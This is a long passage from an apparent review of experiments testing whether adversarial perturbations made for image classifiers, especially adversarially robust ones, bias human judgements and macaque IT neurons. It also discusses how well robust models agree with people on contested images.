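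The fixed-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues also counts against an explanation based on overlap alone. If a perturbation towards "cat" consisted of truck patterns, a new network trained on it would learn that truck patterns mean "cat", which would not help it recognise real cats. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the new network learns from useful features that interfere with each other. This explanation can work only if the perturbation includes enough evidence for the target. The most efficient attack includes some, so superposition could still be a partial cause.

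Images made from static fit the other explanations better. Dujmović and colleagues had made their static images in much the same way as Salvatore and colleagues, and people matched the Dujmović images to their classes only at chance level. But a perturbation that starts from a photograph may contain different patterns from one that starts from static.

Adversarial perturbations transfer better from slightly robust networks, which is consistent with both entanglement and superposition. Light adversarial training may favour fragments that many networks share, or it may reduce overlap between features, so that a larger share of each perturbation is evidence for the target class.

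A forced-choice experiment with the right options would distinguish the explanations more directly. Researchers could perturb a photograph of a dog towards "cat", calculate which third class the network's overlaps bring in most strongly, and ask people whether the result looks more like a cat, that third class or a class chosen at random. Entanglement predicts that people will favour "cat", and strong interference predicts that some will favour the third class. If the perturbation contains no pattern people can read, their choices should match those for the same photograph with random noise of equal size.

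## Small perturbations viewed without a time limit (2023)

In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues published forced-choice experiments close to this design, but did not choose the classes by their overlap inside a network. They showed people two perturbed versions of the same photograph and asked a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" People could look for as long as they wanted. The perturbation sizes were ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16, compared with 32 in the brief-exposure experiment by Elsayed and colleagues. At ε = 2, the two versions look almost identical.

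### Three ways to pair the images

Both versions in a pair come from one photograph, so the object it shows gives people no reason to prefer either. The researchers paired the versions in three ways:

- **Own class.** The photograph shows a cat. The researchers perturb one version so that networks become more confident that it is a cat, and the other so that they become less confident.
- **Mirrored.** The photograph shows something else, such as an omelette. One version has a perturbation towards "cat". The other has the same perturbation flipped left to right, so it keeps its strength and texture but no longer lines up with the picture.
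- **Two targets.** One version of the omelette has a perturbation towards "cat" and the other has one towards "truck". People choose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others.

The own-class and mirrored experiments used cats, dogs, birds and bottles as targets. The two-target experiment paired sheep with chairs, dogs with bottles, cats with trucks, and elephants with clocks. About 100 people took part online for each class or pair of classes. Each person judged 96 pairs of images, plus eight with an obvious answer, such as an unaltered dog beside a cat. The task ended early for anyone who got one obvious pair wrong (two in the two-target experiment). The reported statistics imply that each experiment used 1,536 pairs of images, which would be 96 for each class or pair of classes at each perturbation size.

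The researchers made the perturbations by attacking six ImageNet networks together in many small gradient steps. At each step they randomly rotated, shrank and shifted the picture, because people at home would sit at different distances and angles from their screens. They also included the layer that imitates retinal blur, but found no reliable sign that it made the perturbations much more effective on people.

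### Why a comparison is more sensitive than a name

When people name an object, they report only the class with the most evidence. A faint hint of a cat in a picture of an omelette can't change their answer, because the evidence for an omelette is far stronger. When people compare two versions of the picture, both show the same omelette, so the choice depends on whatever differs between them.

A simple model of noisy judgement shows how people can name the object correctly on every trial and still be biased by a perturbation. Suppose a photograph provides 10 units of evidence for "omelette", a perturbation adds 0.07 units for "cat", and each impression of the evidence varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A viewer would practically never call the picture a cat, with or without the perturbation. But a viewer who has to choose the more cat-like of two versions that differ by those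 0.07 units would pick the one with more evidence for "cat" about 52% of the time.

A bias this small is detectable only over many trials. If each person saw the four sizes equally often, 24 of their pairs had ε = 2, and a rate of 52% means choosing the predicted version about 12.5 times instead of 12. That difference is too small to distinguish one person from someone guessing. But 389 people would make over 9,000 such choices, and if they were all guessing, their average would usually fall within one percentage point of 50%.

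Limiting the choices also helps people in hearing experiments. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) used garbled voice commands that a speech recogniser understood but no listener in an earlier study could transcribe. When people heard such a clip played forwards and backwards, they picked the version containing English 70.6% of the time. They also chose the word that completed a familiar phrase 67.6% of the time. Chance was 50% in both tasks.

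Veerabadran and colleagues used a separate task with single perturbed images to check that people could still name the objects, and people made relatively few errors, even at ε = 16. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that people making the comparisons typically felt their choices were arbitrary. The perturbations therefore biased people who apparently could not identify the class in them.

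### How large the bias was

In all three experiments, people were more likely than chance to choose the version that the networks' responses predicted. The table gives the bias averaged over the four perturbation sizes, and the statistical significance at the smallest size alone.

| Experiment | People | Extra choices per hundred beyond chance (95% interval) | Significance at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
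| Own class | 389 | 3 to 5 | p = 0.002 |
| Mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 | p < 0.001 |
| Two targets | 389 | 5 to 7 | p = 0.002 |

At ε = 2 in the two-target experiment, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time, or 2 more choices per hundred than chance. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 3 extra choices. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk about the study he co-wrote, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) gave the bias at this size as 2% to 3%. The bias grew with the perturbation in all three experiments. For the two-target average across all four sizes to reach 5 to 7 extra choices, the three larger sizes must have averaged about 6 to 9. Some classes swayed people more than others, but the bias was above chance for every class and every pair of classes.

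Networks responded far more strongly than people did. For the same choice at ε = 2, a network that the researchers had not attacked preferred the predicted version 85.3% of the time, about 35 percentage points above chance, compared with 2 points for people.

Inattention probably explains little of this difference. Even if people had guessed blindly on half of the pairs, an overall score of 52% would mean only 54% on the rest. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest more substantial reasons. People learn from a richer world than a collection of photographs and use vision for many purposes besides naming objects. They also perceive scenes as separate objects in three dimensions, and their brains contain feedback connections that ordinary networks lack. The researchers cite work in which adding each of these to networks improved robustness, but they did not test which of them protects people.

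Sohl-Dickstein showed his audience an ε = 2 pair and estimated that about 50% more people raised their hands for the predicted image than for the other. That is a 60 to 40 split, much larger than the average in the experiment, but he tried only one pair and people could see how others voted.

Veerabadran and colleagues warn that a weak effect on each person could still be reliable across a population. For example, someone might make a politician's photograph look slightly more cat-like. The researchers leave open whether an attack could make the politician seem more trustworthy. The size of such an effect in daily life is unknown. People looking at a news photograph don't have a nearly identical version beside it, and they aren't asked which one looks more like a cat.

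### What the controls exclude

Each way of pairing the images allows a different simple explanation. Perturbing a photograph of a cat towards "cat" might sharpen it, and perturbing it away from "cat" might blur it. In the own-class experiment, people could then have chosen the clearer picture without perceiving anything specific to cats.

The two-target experiment rules this out because people answer both questions about the same pair. Someone who always chose the sharper version would be right about one class and wrong about the other, which averages 50%. The question is also odd, since neither omelette looks like a cat or a truck. People may have interpreted it in different ways, but that would add noise rather than bias them towards the correct target.

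However, the choice in the two-target experiment could depend on something as simple as colour. Nakkiran had remarked that an attack towards "plane" may make a picture bluer, so people asked for the more plane-like version might just choose the bluer one. Colour would still be information about the class, though very basic.

The mirrored experiment controls for overall colour, because flipping a perturbation does not change its average tint. But a separate test showed that the unflipped perturbations made the pictures look more distorted, so people might have chosen those pictures because of the distortion. Veerabadran and colleagues report further evidence that distortion did not drive the choices.

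The two experiments therefore complement each other, but neither is designed to rule out both colour and distortion. Researchers could combine them by showing an omelette perturbed towards "cat" beside its mirrored control and asking about cats in some blocks and trucks in others. A preference for the unmirrored version that appeared only when people were asked about cats could not come from overall tint or general distortion.

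The researchers also checked whether a few unusual pictures accounted for the average effect, and found no sign of this in the two-target experiment. People were not reliably more sensitive to conspicuous perturbations, such as texture painted across a plain sky. When the researchers shuffled the data, the effects disappeared.

No independent group appears to have published a direct replication or critique of these experiments by late 2026. *Author Correction* (2024), by Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, changed only image credits and references. The three experiments support one another to some extent, since they used different comparisons and over 1,100 participants in total, but one team designed all of them. The responses are public, so others could reanalyse them.

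### Convolutional networks and attention

Veerabadran and colleagues then asked whether the effect depends on the design of the attacked network. Convolutional networks apply small filters across an image and combine local patterns into larger ones, a design inspired by the visual cortex. Vision transformers use self-attention, which lets distant patches of an image influence one another directly. The researchers trained two networks of each kind on the same large collection of photographs and then on ImageNet, and attacked all four. The two kinds were about equally accurate.

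In a repeat of the two-target experiment, people chose the predicted version 51.5% of the time for perturbations from the convolutional networks and 52.5% for those from the attention networks. Both rates were reliably above chance, but the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

A direct comparison gave a much clearer result. The researchers made two versions of each photograph at ε = 16, one with each kind of network, both perturbed towards the same class. They asked 396 people which version looked more like that class, and people chose the one made with the attention network 60% to 63% of the time.

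Veerabadran and colleagues connect this preference with shape. On pictures where shape and texture conflicted, the attention networks classified by shape 46.9% of the time and the convolutional ones 41.7%. The perturbations from the attention networks also contained more edges, often along the contours of the original object. The researchers smoothed each perturbation, ran an edge detector over it and counted the edge elements. People tended to choose the version with more edges, but the rank correlation was only 0.16.

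The comparison can't show that attention networks represent classes more like people do. Both versions had the same target, so people who preferred stronger contours for any reason would have chosen the attention version. Asking about an unrelated class for the same pairs would have revealed such a preference. In the repeat of the two-target experiment, where a general preference for contours can't favor attention networks, their estimated advantage was only one percentage point (95% interval: 0 to 2 points).

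### Image statistics or network design

Since both designs produced perturbations that swayed people, Veerabadran and colleagues argue that the effect cannot depend mainly on how closely a network resembles the anatomy of the visual cortex. They attribute it to people and networks both being sensitive to "higher-order statistics of natural images". These statistics describe complex regularities, such as the way short edges line up to form a contour, while low-order statistics describe simpler properties, such as average brightness, contrast and how similar neighbouring pixels tend to be.

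The first part of the argument is sound within limits. A design that lets distant patches interact directly is unlike the visual cortex, yet its perturbations worked at least as well as those from the other design. However, the researchers compared only two designs and trained both on the same photographs and labels, so either image statistics or shared labels could explain the result. A stronger test would keep the design fixed and change the training images, or train a network on the same images without labels.

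The mirrored experiment provides most of the evidence that the statistics are higher-order. A flipped perturbation has the same contrast and average colour as the original, so people must have responded to how the perturbation fits the picture. The result rules out some simple properties but does not identify the regularities that people used. Contours are a plausible candidate, given the correlation with edges.

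### Whether people respond to what fools the network

A reliable bias shows that people pick up some information about the target class, but they may not be responding to the part of the perturbation that changes the network's label. For example, a perturbation towards "cat" might slightly darken a curve so that it suggests an ear, and also add fine grain across the whole picture. People could lean towards "cat" because of the curve while the network changes its label because of the grain.

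Comparing individual pairs gives only weak evidence that people and networks respond to a common cue. The pairs that swayed people most also tended to sway a network the researchers had not attacked, with rank correlations of 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the own-class, mirrored and two-target experiments. Chance variation could hide closer agreement, because only about 25 people would have judged each pair if the researchers divided them evenly. But larger perturbations sway both people and networks more, which could produce some correlation even if they responded to different cues.

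The attack probably favoured patterns that people can use, because its perturbations had to work on six networks and at many rotations and sizes. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging perturbations from several networks brings out features that people can recognise. A perturbation computed for one network and one view may contain fewer features that people respond to.

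The result also leaves open whether people perceive non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues had pointed out that a perturbation can't reverse a robust feature but can shift it slightly towards the target. People comparing two versions of an image can detect a slight shift towards "cat". The network's label might therefore change because the perturbation reverses non-robust features, while people respond only to the small shift in robust ones. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that images made with robust models can affect people even if the models correspond only partly to human vision.

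Repeating the two-target experiment with perturbations of the same sizes computed on a robust model could separate the two possibilities. These perturbations should contain few fragile patterns but still shift the robust features. If they swayed people at least as much as perturbations from a standard model, the fragile patterns would not be needed to explain the bias.

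## Robust models tested against human judgement and monkey neurons (2020–2026)

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust models to perturb photographs. Each person saw a single picture and said what it was, whereas Veerabadran and colleagues had people compare pictures side by side. The robust models' perturbations changed what most people reported, while those from a standard model had almost no effect.

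### Changing what people report

The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a blank screen with no mask. They then chose one of nine labels, such as dog, bird, crab or insect, without a time limit. The researchers made the perturbations with four ResNet-50 networks. One had standard training, and the other three had adversarial training with ℓ2 limits of 1, 3 and 10, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

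Most of the tests used perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 30. Gaziv and colleagues estimated that random changes of this size do not affect what people see, and that two ImageNet photographs typically lie about 130 apart. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a length of 30 changes each value by about 20 steps out of 255, which is more than the largest perturbation Veerabadran and colleagues used (16) and less than the one in the brief-exposure experiment by Elsayed and colleagues (32). People can see perturbations of length 30.

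Some perturbations only pushed the picture away from its own class. At a length of 30, those from the model trained with a limit of 3 led people to give a different class about 90% of the time. Other perturbations aimed at a particular class. With the models trained at limits of 3 and 10, people chose the target about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. As a control, the researchers blended each picture with a real photograph of the target class, up to the same length. This did not make people choose the target more often, so the robust models' perturbations were much more effective than blending for the same size of change.

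The method also worked from other starting images. People chose the target 51% of the time when the original was a photograph of one of the same nine classes from another collection, and 55% when it came from the internet or social media. The rate was 70% when the starting image was random noise, although the resulting pictures often looked unconvincing for some classes.

Longer viewing had restored the original class for most of Elsayed and colleagues' images, but in Gaziv and colleagues' study, viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. Gaziv and colleagues describe the perturbations as "wormholes" that lead from one percept to a very different one nearby. But if most people no longer see a dog in an altered dog image after looking at it for nearly a second, it is doubtful that they are mistaken. By Elsayed and colleagues' standard of considered judgement, the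 perturbation may have changed the true class.

People were also less sensitive than networks. A perturbation had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as those of another robust ResNet-50 trained from different starting weights.

These results fit the idea that people respond to shifts in robust features. They don't show that people ignore fragile patterns, because a test in which people name a single picture could easily miss a bias as small as the one standard models produced in side-by-side comparisons.

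### Helping people learn categories

If a robust model can add visible evidence for a wrong class, it should also be able to strengthen the evidence for the right one. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) showed 62 people photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. People correctly named 75% of the original photographs and 84% of those that a robust model had altered, within an ℓ2 limit of 20, to raise its own score for the correct class. Three conventional methods of adjusting contrast, lighting or colour had no significant effect, although they changed the pixels more.

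The model's score for the correct class also predicted which unaltered photographs people would find hard. Across all pairs of one correct and one incorrect human answer, the score was higher for the photograph answered correctly about 72% of the time.

The researchers then used the model to teach people unfamiliar categories: four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, and benign or precancerous colon tissue. Learners saw 128 training images and received feedback after each one. In the experimental group, the model selected easier images at first and exaggerated the features of each image's class. The exaggeration had an ℓ2 limit of 8, which halved after every 16 images. The last 32 training images were unaltered and chosen at random, as were the 40 test images.

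| Training | Moths, test accuracy | Skin lesions, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 47% | 38% |
| Easier images first, no alterations | 49% | 44% |
| Altered images, no selection | 58% | 45% |
| Both | 60% | 47% |

Random guessing would give 25% accuracy in both tasks. Across all three tasks, the full method increased the margin above chance by 33% to 72% and shortened training time by 20% to 23%. Its advantage in accuracy over altering the images alone was not statistically significant.

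Like the networks tested by Ilyas and colleagues, the learners trained on altered images and then had to classify unaltered ones. The learners' improvement shows that the changes highlighted features that also occur in ordinary pictures. For example, one moth has a distinctive spot on each wing, which the model enlarged. The model could also help by reducing distractions, such as by blurring or nearly erasing the buffalo behind an antelope.

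Talbot and colleagues warn that learners may get an oversimplified picture of a class from the model. Strongly altered images of benign moles tended to look like smooth, uniform blobs, although real benign moles vary much more. Most of the skin images came from people with pale skin, so learners could also pick up that bias.

### How sensitive single neurons are

Researchers can record from monkeys' brains to see whether such perturbations affect the neurons that help recognise objects. They usually record from the inferotemporal cortex (IT), the last of the areas that process an object's appearance. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how much small perturbations could change the activity of 21 recording sites in a macaque's IT.

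The researchers could not calculate a neuron's input gradient, so they fitted a robust network to the recordings and computed perturbations on that network. They then showed the perturbed images to the monkey and refitted the network to the new responses. They repeated this cycle over six days. At the smallest perturbation size, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last.

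To compare neurons with artificial units, the researchers divided each response change by the spread of that neuron's or unit's responses to ordinary images. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units near the output of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units of two robust networks. The neurons could be more sensitive than this, because the researchers attacked an imperfect copy of them but attacked the artificial units directly.

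A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of just over 2.5 was enough, on average, to make a site respond to its least preferred class of image as strongly as to its most preferred. If the image measures 224 by 224 pixels, that is an average change of less than 2 steps out of 255 per colour value. At a length of 10, the perturbed images produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred class, though they usually didn't look like that class.

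Guo and colleagues measured individual neural sites, so their result does not show that monkeys are easier to fool than robust networks. Recognising an object depends on many neurons, and a perturbation that strongly affects one site may leave the overall pattern of activity close enough to the usual pattern for a dog that the animal still sees a dog. The result may therefore be compatible with the stability of human perception, even though the two seem to conflict.

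### Controlling neurons with a model

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to change the activity of chosen IT sites without disturbing their neighbours. Reznik and colleagues list the study among those that used adversarially trained networks. On the first day of each experiment, the researchers recorded the responses of about ten sites to natural images and fitted the model to those responses. On the second day, they showed the monkey new photographs perturbed using the model.

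Across four experiments in three monkeys, the intended change was typically 2.7 times the normal spread of the responses. On a single image, it was about 2.5 times as large as the unintended change in other directions. Averaging over images made the unintended change smaller, because it varied from one image to the next. The researchers describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible, but they did not test this on viewers.

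In simulations, adding the same pattern to every photograph had no net effect in the intended direction, so each photograph needed its own perturbation. The model predicted larger effects than the monkeys showed, so it did not fully match their neurons.

A successful perturbation shows that a model captures something the neurons respond to, but not that adversarial training is the reason. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a robust ResNet-50 with a standard one. The researchers fitted both models to sites in face-selective parts of IT, and the two predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. They then used each model to alter ten photographs in graded steps, each intended to raise or lower a site's activity by a known amount.

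The correlation between intended and measured activity was 0.855 for images made with the robust model and 0.470 for those made with the standard model. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The researchers noticed that the robust model changed the contours of faces, while the standard model relied more on local texture such as hair and fur. They also made images that one model predicted would excite a site and the other predicted would suppress it. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

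The group has since tested more networks. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that a robust vision transformer also controlled neurons consistently. Reznik and colleagues cite the full study, *Parametric neural control differentiates top neural network models of primate visual cortex* (2026), as evidence that robust models control neurons better than other models do.

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, another abstract by members of the group, attributes some models' failure to their tendency to produce changes of high spatial frequency, which affect the neurons less. But some of these models could still predict which images made with other models would work. A standard model may therefore represent much of what the neurons respond to, even though its own gradient points to fine detail, where smaller changes are enough to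 alter its score.

### Images that match for a model but not for people

The experiments so far tested whether a change that matters to a robust model also matters to a person or a neuron. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models and people ignore the same changes. A model metamer is a synthetic image that produces the same responses as a natural image at some stage of a network. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise the object in the metamer.

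People often could not recognise metamers made from the late stages of standard networks. They recognised metamers from robust networks more often, consistent with the pictures that Engstrom and colleagues recovered from such networks, but still less often than the networks did. A network's robustness also poorly predicted how recognisable its metamers were. Other networks tended to fail on the same metamers as people, so each network seems to be insensitive to some differences that affect both people and other networks.

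*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) compared networks with human judgement by adjusting the pixels of an image until two networks confidently gave it different labels, then asking people to classify it. With networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, people tended to agree with the robust network rather than the standard one. When both networks were robust, the images often showed nothing that people could recognise.

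Such images are as hard to interpret as fooling images, because the networks could not answer "none of these". Images in which people do see an object would better test whether networks and people put the boundary between two classes in the same place.

### Robust models and macaque cortex

Robust models could also resemble one another without resembling the brain. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared networks with recordings from two macaques. The recordings included 100 neurons from each animal, made while the monkeys viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight classes.

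For each pair of classes, such as cars and chairs, the researchers found the weighted sum of responses that best separated them. This sum gives each image a score for how car-like or chair-like it is. They calculated these scores for every network and monkey, then measured the correlation between two sets of scores within a class. Two sets of scores can both classify nearly every image correctly and still have a low correlation if they differ on which cars are most chair-like.

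| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard models with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| Nine robust models with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Robust models with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made networks more similar to one another but no more similar to the monkeys. Among the standard models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed less with the monkeys. The comparison included only two monkeys, and Qian and colleagues point out that the objects may not matter to monkeys as they do to people.

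The result is compatible with Prince and colleagues' finding that the robust model gave better neural control. Their two models also predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well, and the robust model's advantage appeared only when the researchers used the models to change a photograph. A correlation over ordinary images mostly reflects the variation already present in those images. A model can match how neurons respond to that variation while still responding to other changes that barely affect the neurons.

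### Pictures on which robust models disagree

Reznik and colleagues wanted contested images that people could recognise, so they adjusted the input to BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet photographs, instead of adjusting pixels. They used four robust classifiers of different designs: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. All four were adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 4 and classified between 71.0% and 79.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly.

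For two classifiers f and g and two classes A and B, the search minimised

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

where x is the generated image. This quantity approaches zero only if f is almost certain that the image shows A and g is almost certain that it shows B. The search repeatedly generated a batch of candidates, scored them with both classifiers, and used the best ones to guide the next batch. It needed no gradients, so a classifier could not appear to agree with people merely because its gradients were hard to follow.

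The study used six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes, drawn from eight classes such as lion, golden retriever, container ship and race car. The researchers ran the search at least eight times for each combination and kept the three images on which the two classifiers disagreed most, which gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Sixty people each classified 168 images, with ten people judging each image. They had no time limit, and they chose between the two labels and rated their confidence.

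| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four models with people, on images made to divide it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The majority of the other nine viewers with each person, on the same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four models with people, on images made to divide two of the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust models with people, on all images | 67.3% on average |
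| One person with another, on all images | 81.3% |
| One of the 17 models with another, on all images | 67.2% |

Viewers' uncertainty can't explain the low agreement between the models and people. On images that all ten people classified the same way, the four models matched them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the models matched 48.0% to 52.6% of their answers, while the majority answer of the other viewers matched about 93%.

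A measure that included confidence was slightly more favourable to the models. On its scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation, ResNet-101 scored 0.102 and ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148, both significantly above zero. These two convolutional models therefore tended to be a little more confident when they agreed with people than when they didn't. The two transformers' scores were not significantly above zero.

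### How choosing the images shapes the figures

The four figures near 50% are easy to misread. On each image, two models gave opposite answers and people had to choose between them, so every choice matched one model and contradicted the other. Agreement across the four models therefore had to average exactly 50%, as the reported figures do, however human-like the models were.

The design allowed individual models to score well above or below 50%. If one had matched people on 86% of its images, the other three would have averaged 38%. Reznik and colleagues simulated this by generating artificial human answers from each model's predictions in turn. The model used to generate the answers reached 85.5% to 87.9% agreement, even on images chosen to divide it from the others. The scores of about 50% with real people therefore show that none of the four models is much closer to people than the others.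 They don't mean that robust models agree with people only half the time on images in general.

The third row of the table avoids the forced average because the model was not used to make those images. On those images, agreement was well above chance, which means that many of the disagreements were specific to the model under attack. Similarly, Feather and colleagues had found that other networks failed to recognise many of the metamers that people could not recognise.

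The 17 further models give the fairest comparison, but the selection of images affects their figures too. The researchers chose images on which two robust models confidently disagree, so the images are likely to be difficult for similar models. Nine of the 17 belong to the same design families as ConvNeXt-L or Swin-L, although the researchers excluded close copies. The 14-percentage-point gap between 67.3% and 81.3% applies to these images and would probably be smaller for a random sample.

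Nobody selected the images to make people disagree. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual viewers may have their own weaknesses, which an experimenter can't easily find without a model of that person's vision. Images chosen to make two particular people disagree would also make human agreement look worse.

The study tested no standard models, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that people agree more with robust models than with standard ones. Among the 17 models it did test, neither accuracy under attack nor size was significantly related to agreement with people, which shows that more robustness is not enough to increase that agreement.

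### When an attack changes the class for people

Accuracy under attack may be an imperfect target. The usual test counts only the original label as correct, which assumes that a perturbation within the allowed size cannot change what the picture shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined that assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best CIFAR-10 model reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, based on how it grew with the size of the model and its training set.

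They then showed people the images that had fooled this model. From a small sample, they estimated that human accuracy under the same attack would also be about 90%, because some of the perturbed images no longer matched their original labels. If people correctly labelled every image that the model did, they must have rejected the original label for about 10 of every 26 images that fooled it.

This is probably much more common when the attacked model is robust, because an attack must then change features that the model shares with people. CIFAR-10 images are also so small that a few altered pixels can make a deer look like a horse. Some of the originals may also have been ambiguous, so researchers need to subtract human errors on the unperturbed images before attributing the rest to the attack.

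A model that kept the original label on all these images would score better on the test but agree less with people. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), which Reznik and colleagues cite as a critique of this kind of robustness, discusses the same risk of models becoming insensitive to changes that matter.

### Why a model can do both

A robust model can guide changes to a photograph that make people report "crab" instead of "dog", and still disagree with them about many contested images. Changing what people report requires only one series of changes that ends in a picture they would call a crab. Those changes may go well past the point where people start to see a crab, so it doesn't matter if the model puts the boundary between dog and crab somewhere else. A search for contested images targets the places where the boundaries differ,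 and it needs to find only a few.

Suppose, for example, that images are points on a flat map, and a model and a person each separate dogs from cats with a straight line. The direction that raises the model's dog score fastest is 60 degrees away from the direction in which images become dog-like fastest to the person. Moving an image 2 units in the model's direction therefore moves it 2 × cos 60° = 1 unit in the person's. Following the model's direction can turn any cat into a dog for the person, but it takes twice as large a change as following the person's own direction.

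The model and the person nevertheless disagree about every image between their lines. If images were spread evenly around the point where the lines cross, they would disagree about a third of them. Testing only those images would give 0% agreement, even though the model is the same. Ordinary photographs mostly lie far from both lines, so agreement on them would be much higher than two thirds.

Reznik and colleagues offer a related explanation. Adversarial training controls a model's answers only near its training photographs, and contested images can lie far outside that region. This is true but can't be the whole explanation. In Gaziv and colleagues' 2023 experiment, a model's perturbations still led people to report the target class when they were up to ten times as large as those it had trained on, so some of what the model learned near the photographs must hold much further away.

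The two studies also used different models. The 2023 experiment relied on networks trained with an ℓ2 limit, and the researchers found that networks trained with an ℓ∞ limit steered people less well. The contested-image study used only ℓ∞-trained models, so its models might do worse at changing people's reports, or the ℓ2 networks might agree with people more often on contested images.

Putting one model through both tests would settle this. Researchers could take an image that the model classifies as a lion but people see as a race car, and change it further along the model's gradient towards "lion". If people soon saw a lion too, the model would be responding to evidence that people also use, but placing the boundary between the categories elsewhere. If the model's confidence kept rising while people still saw a race car, the model would be using a cue that does not suggest a lion to people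 at any strength.
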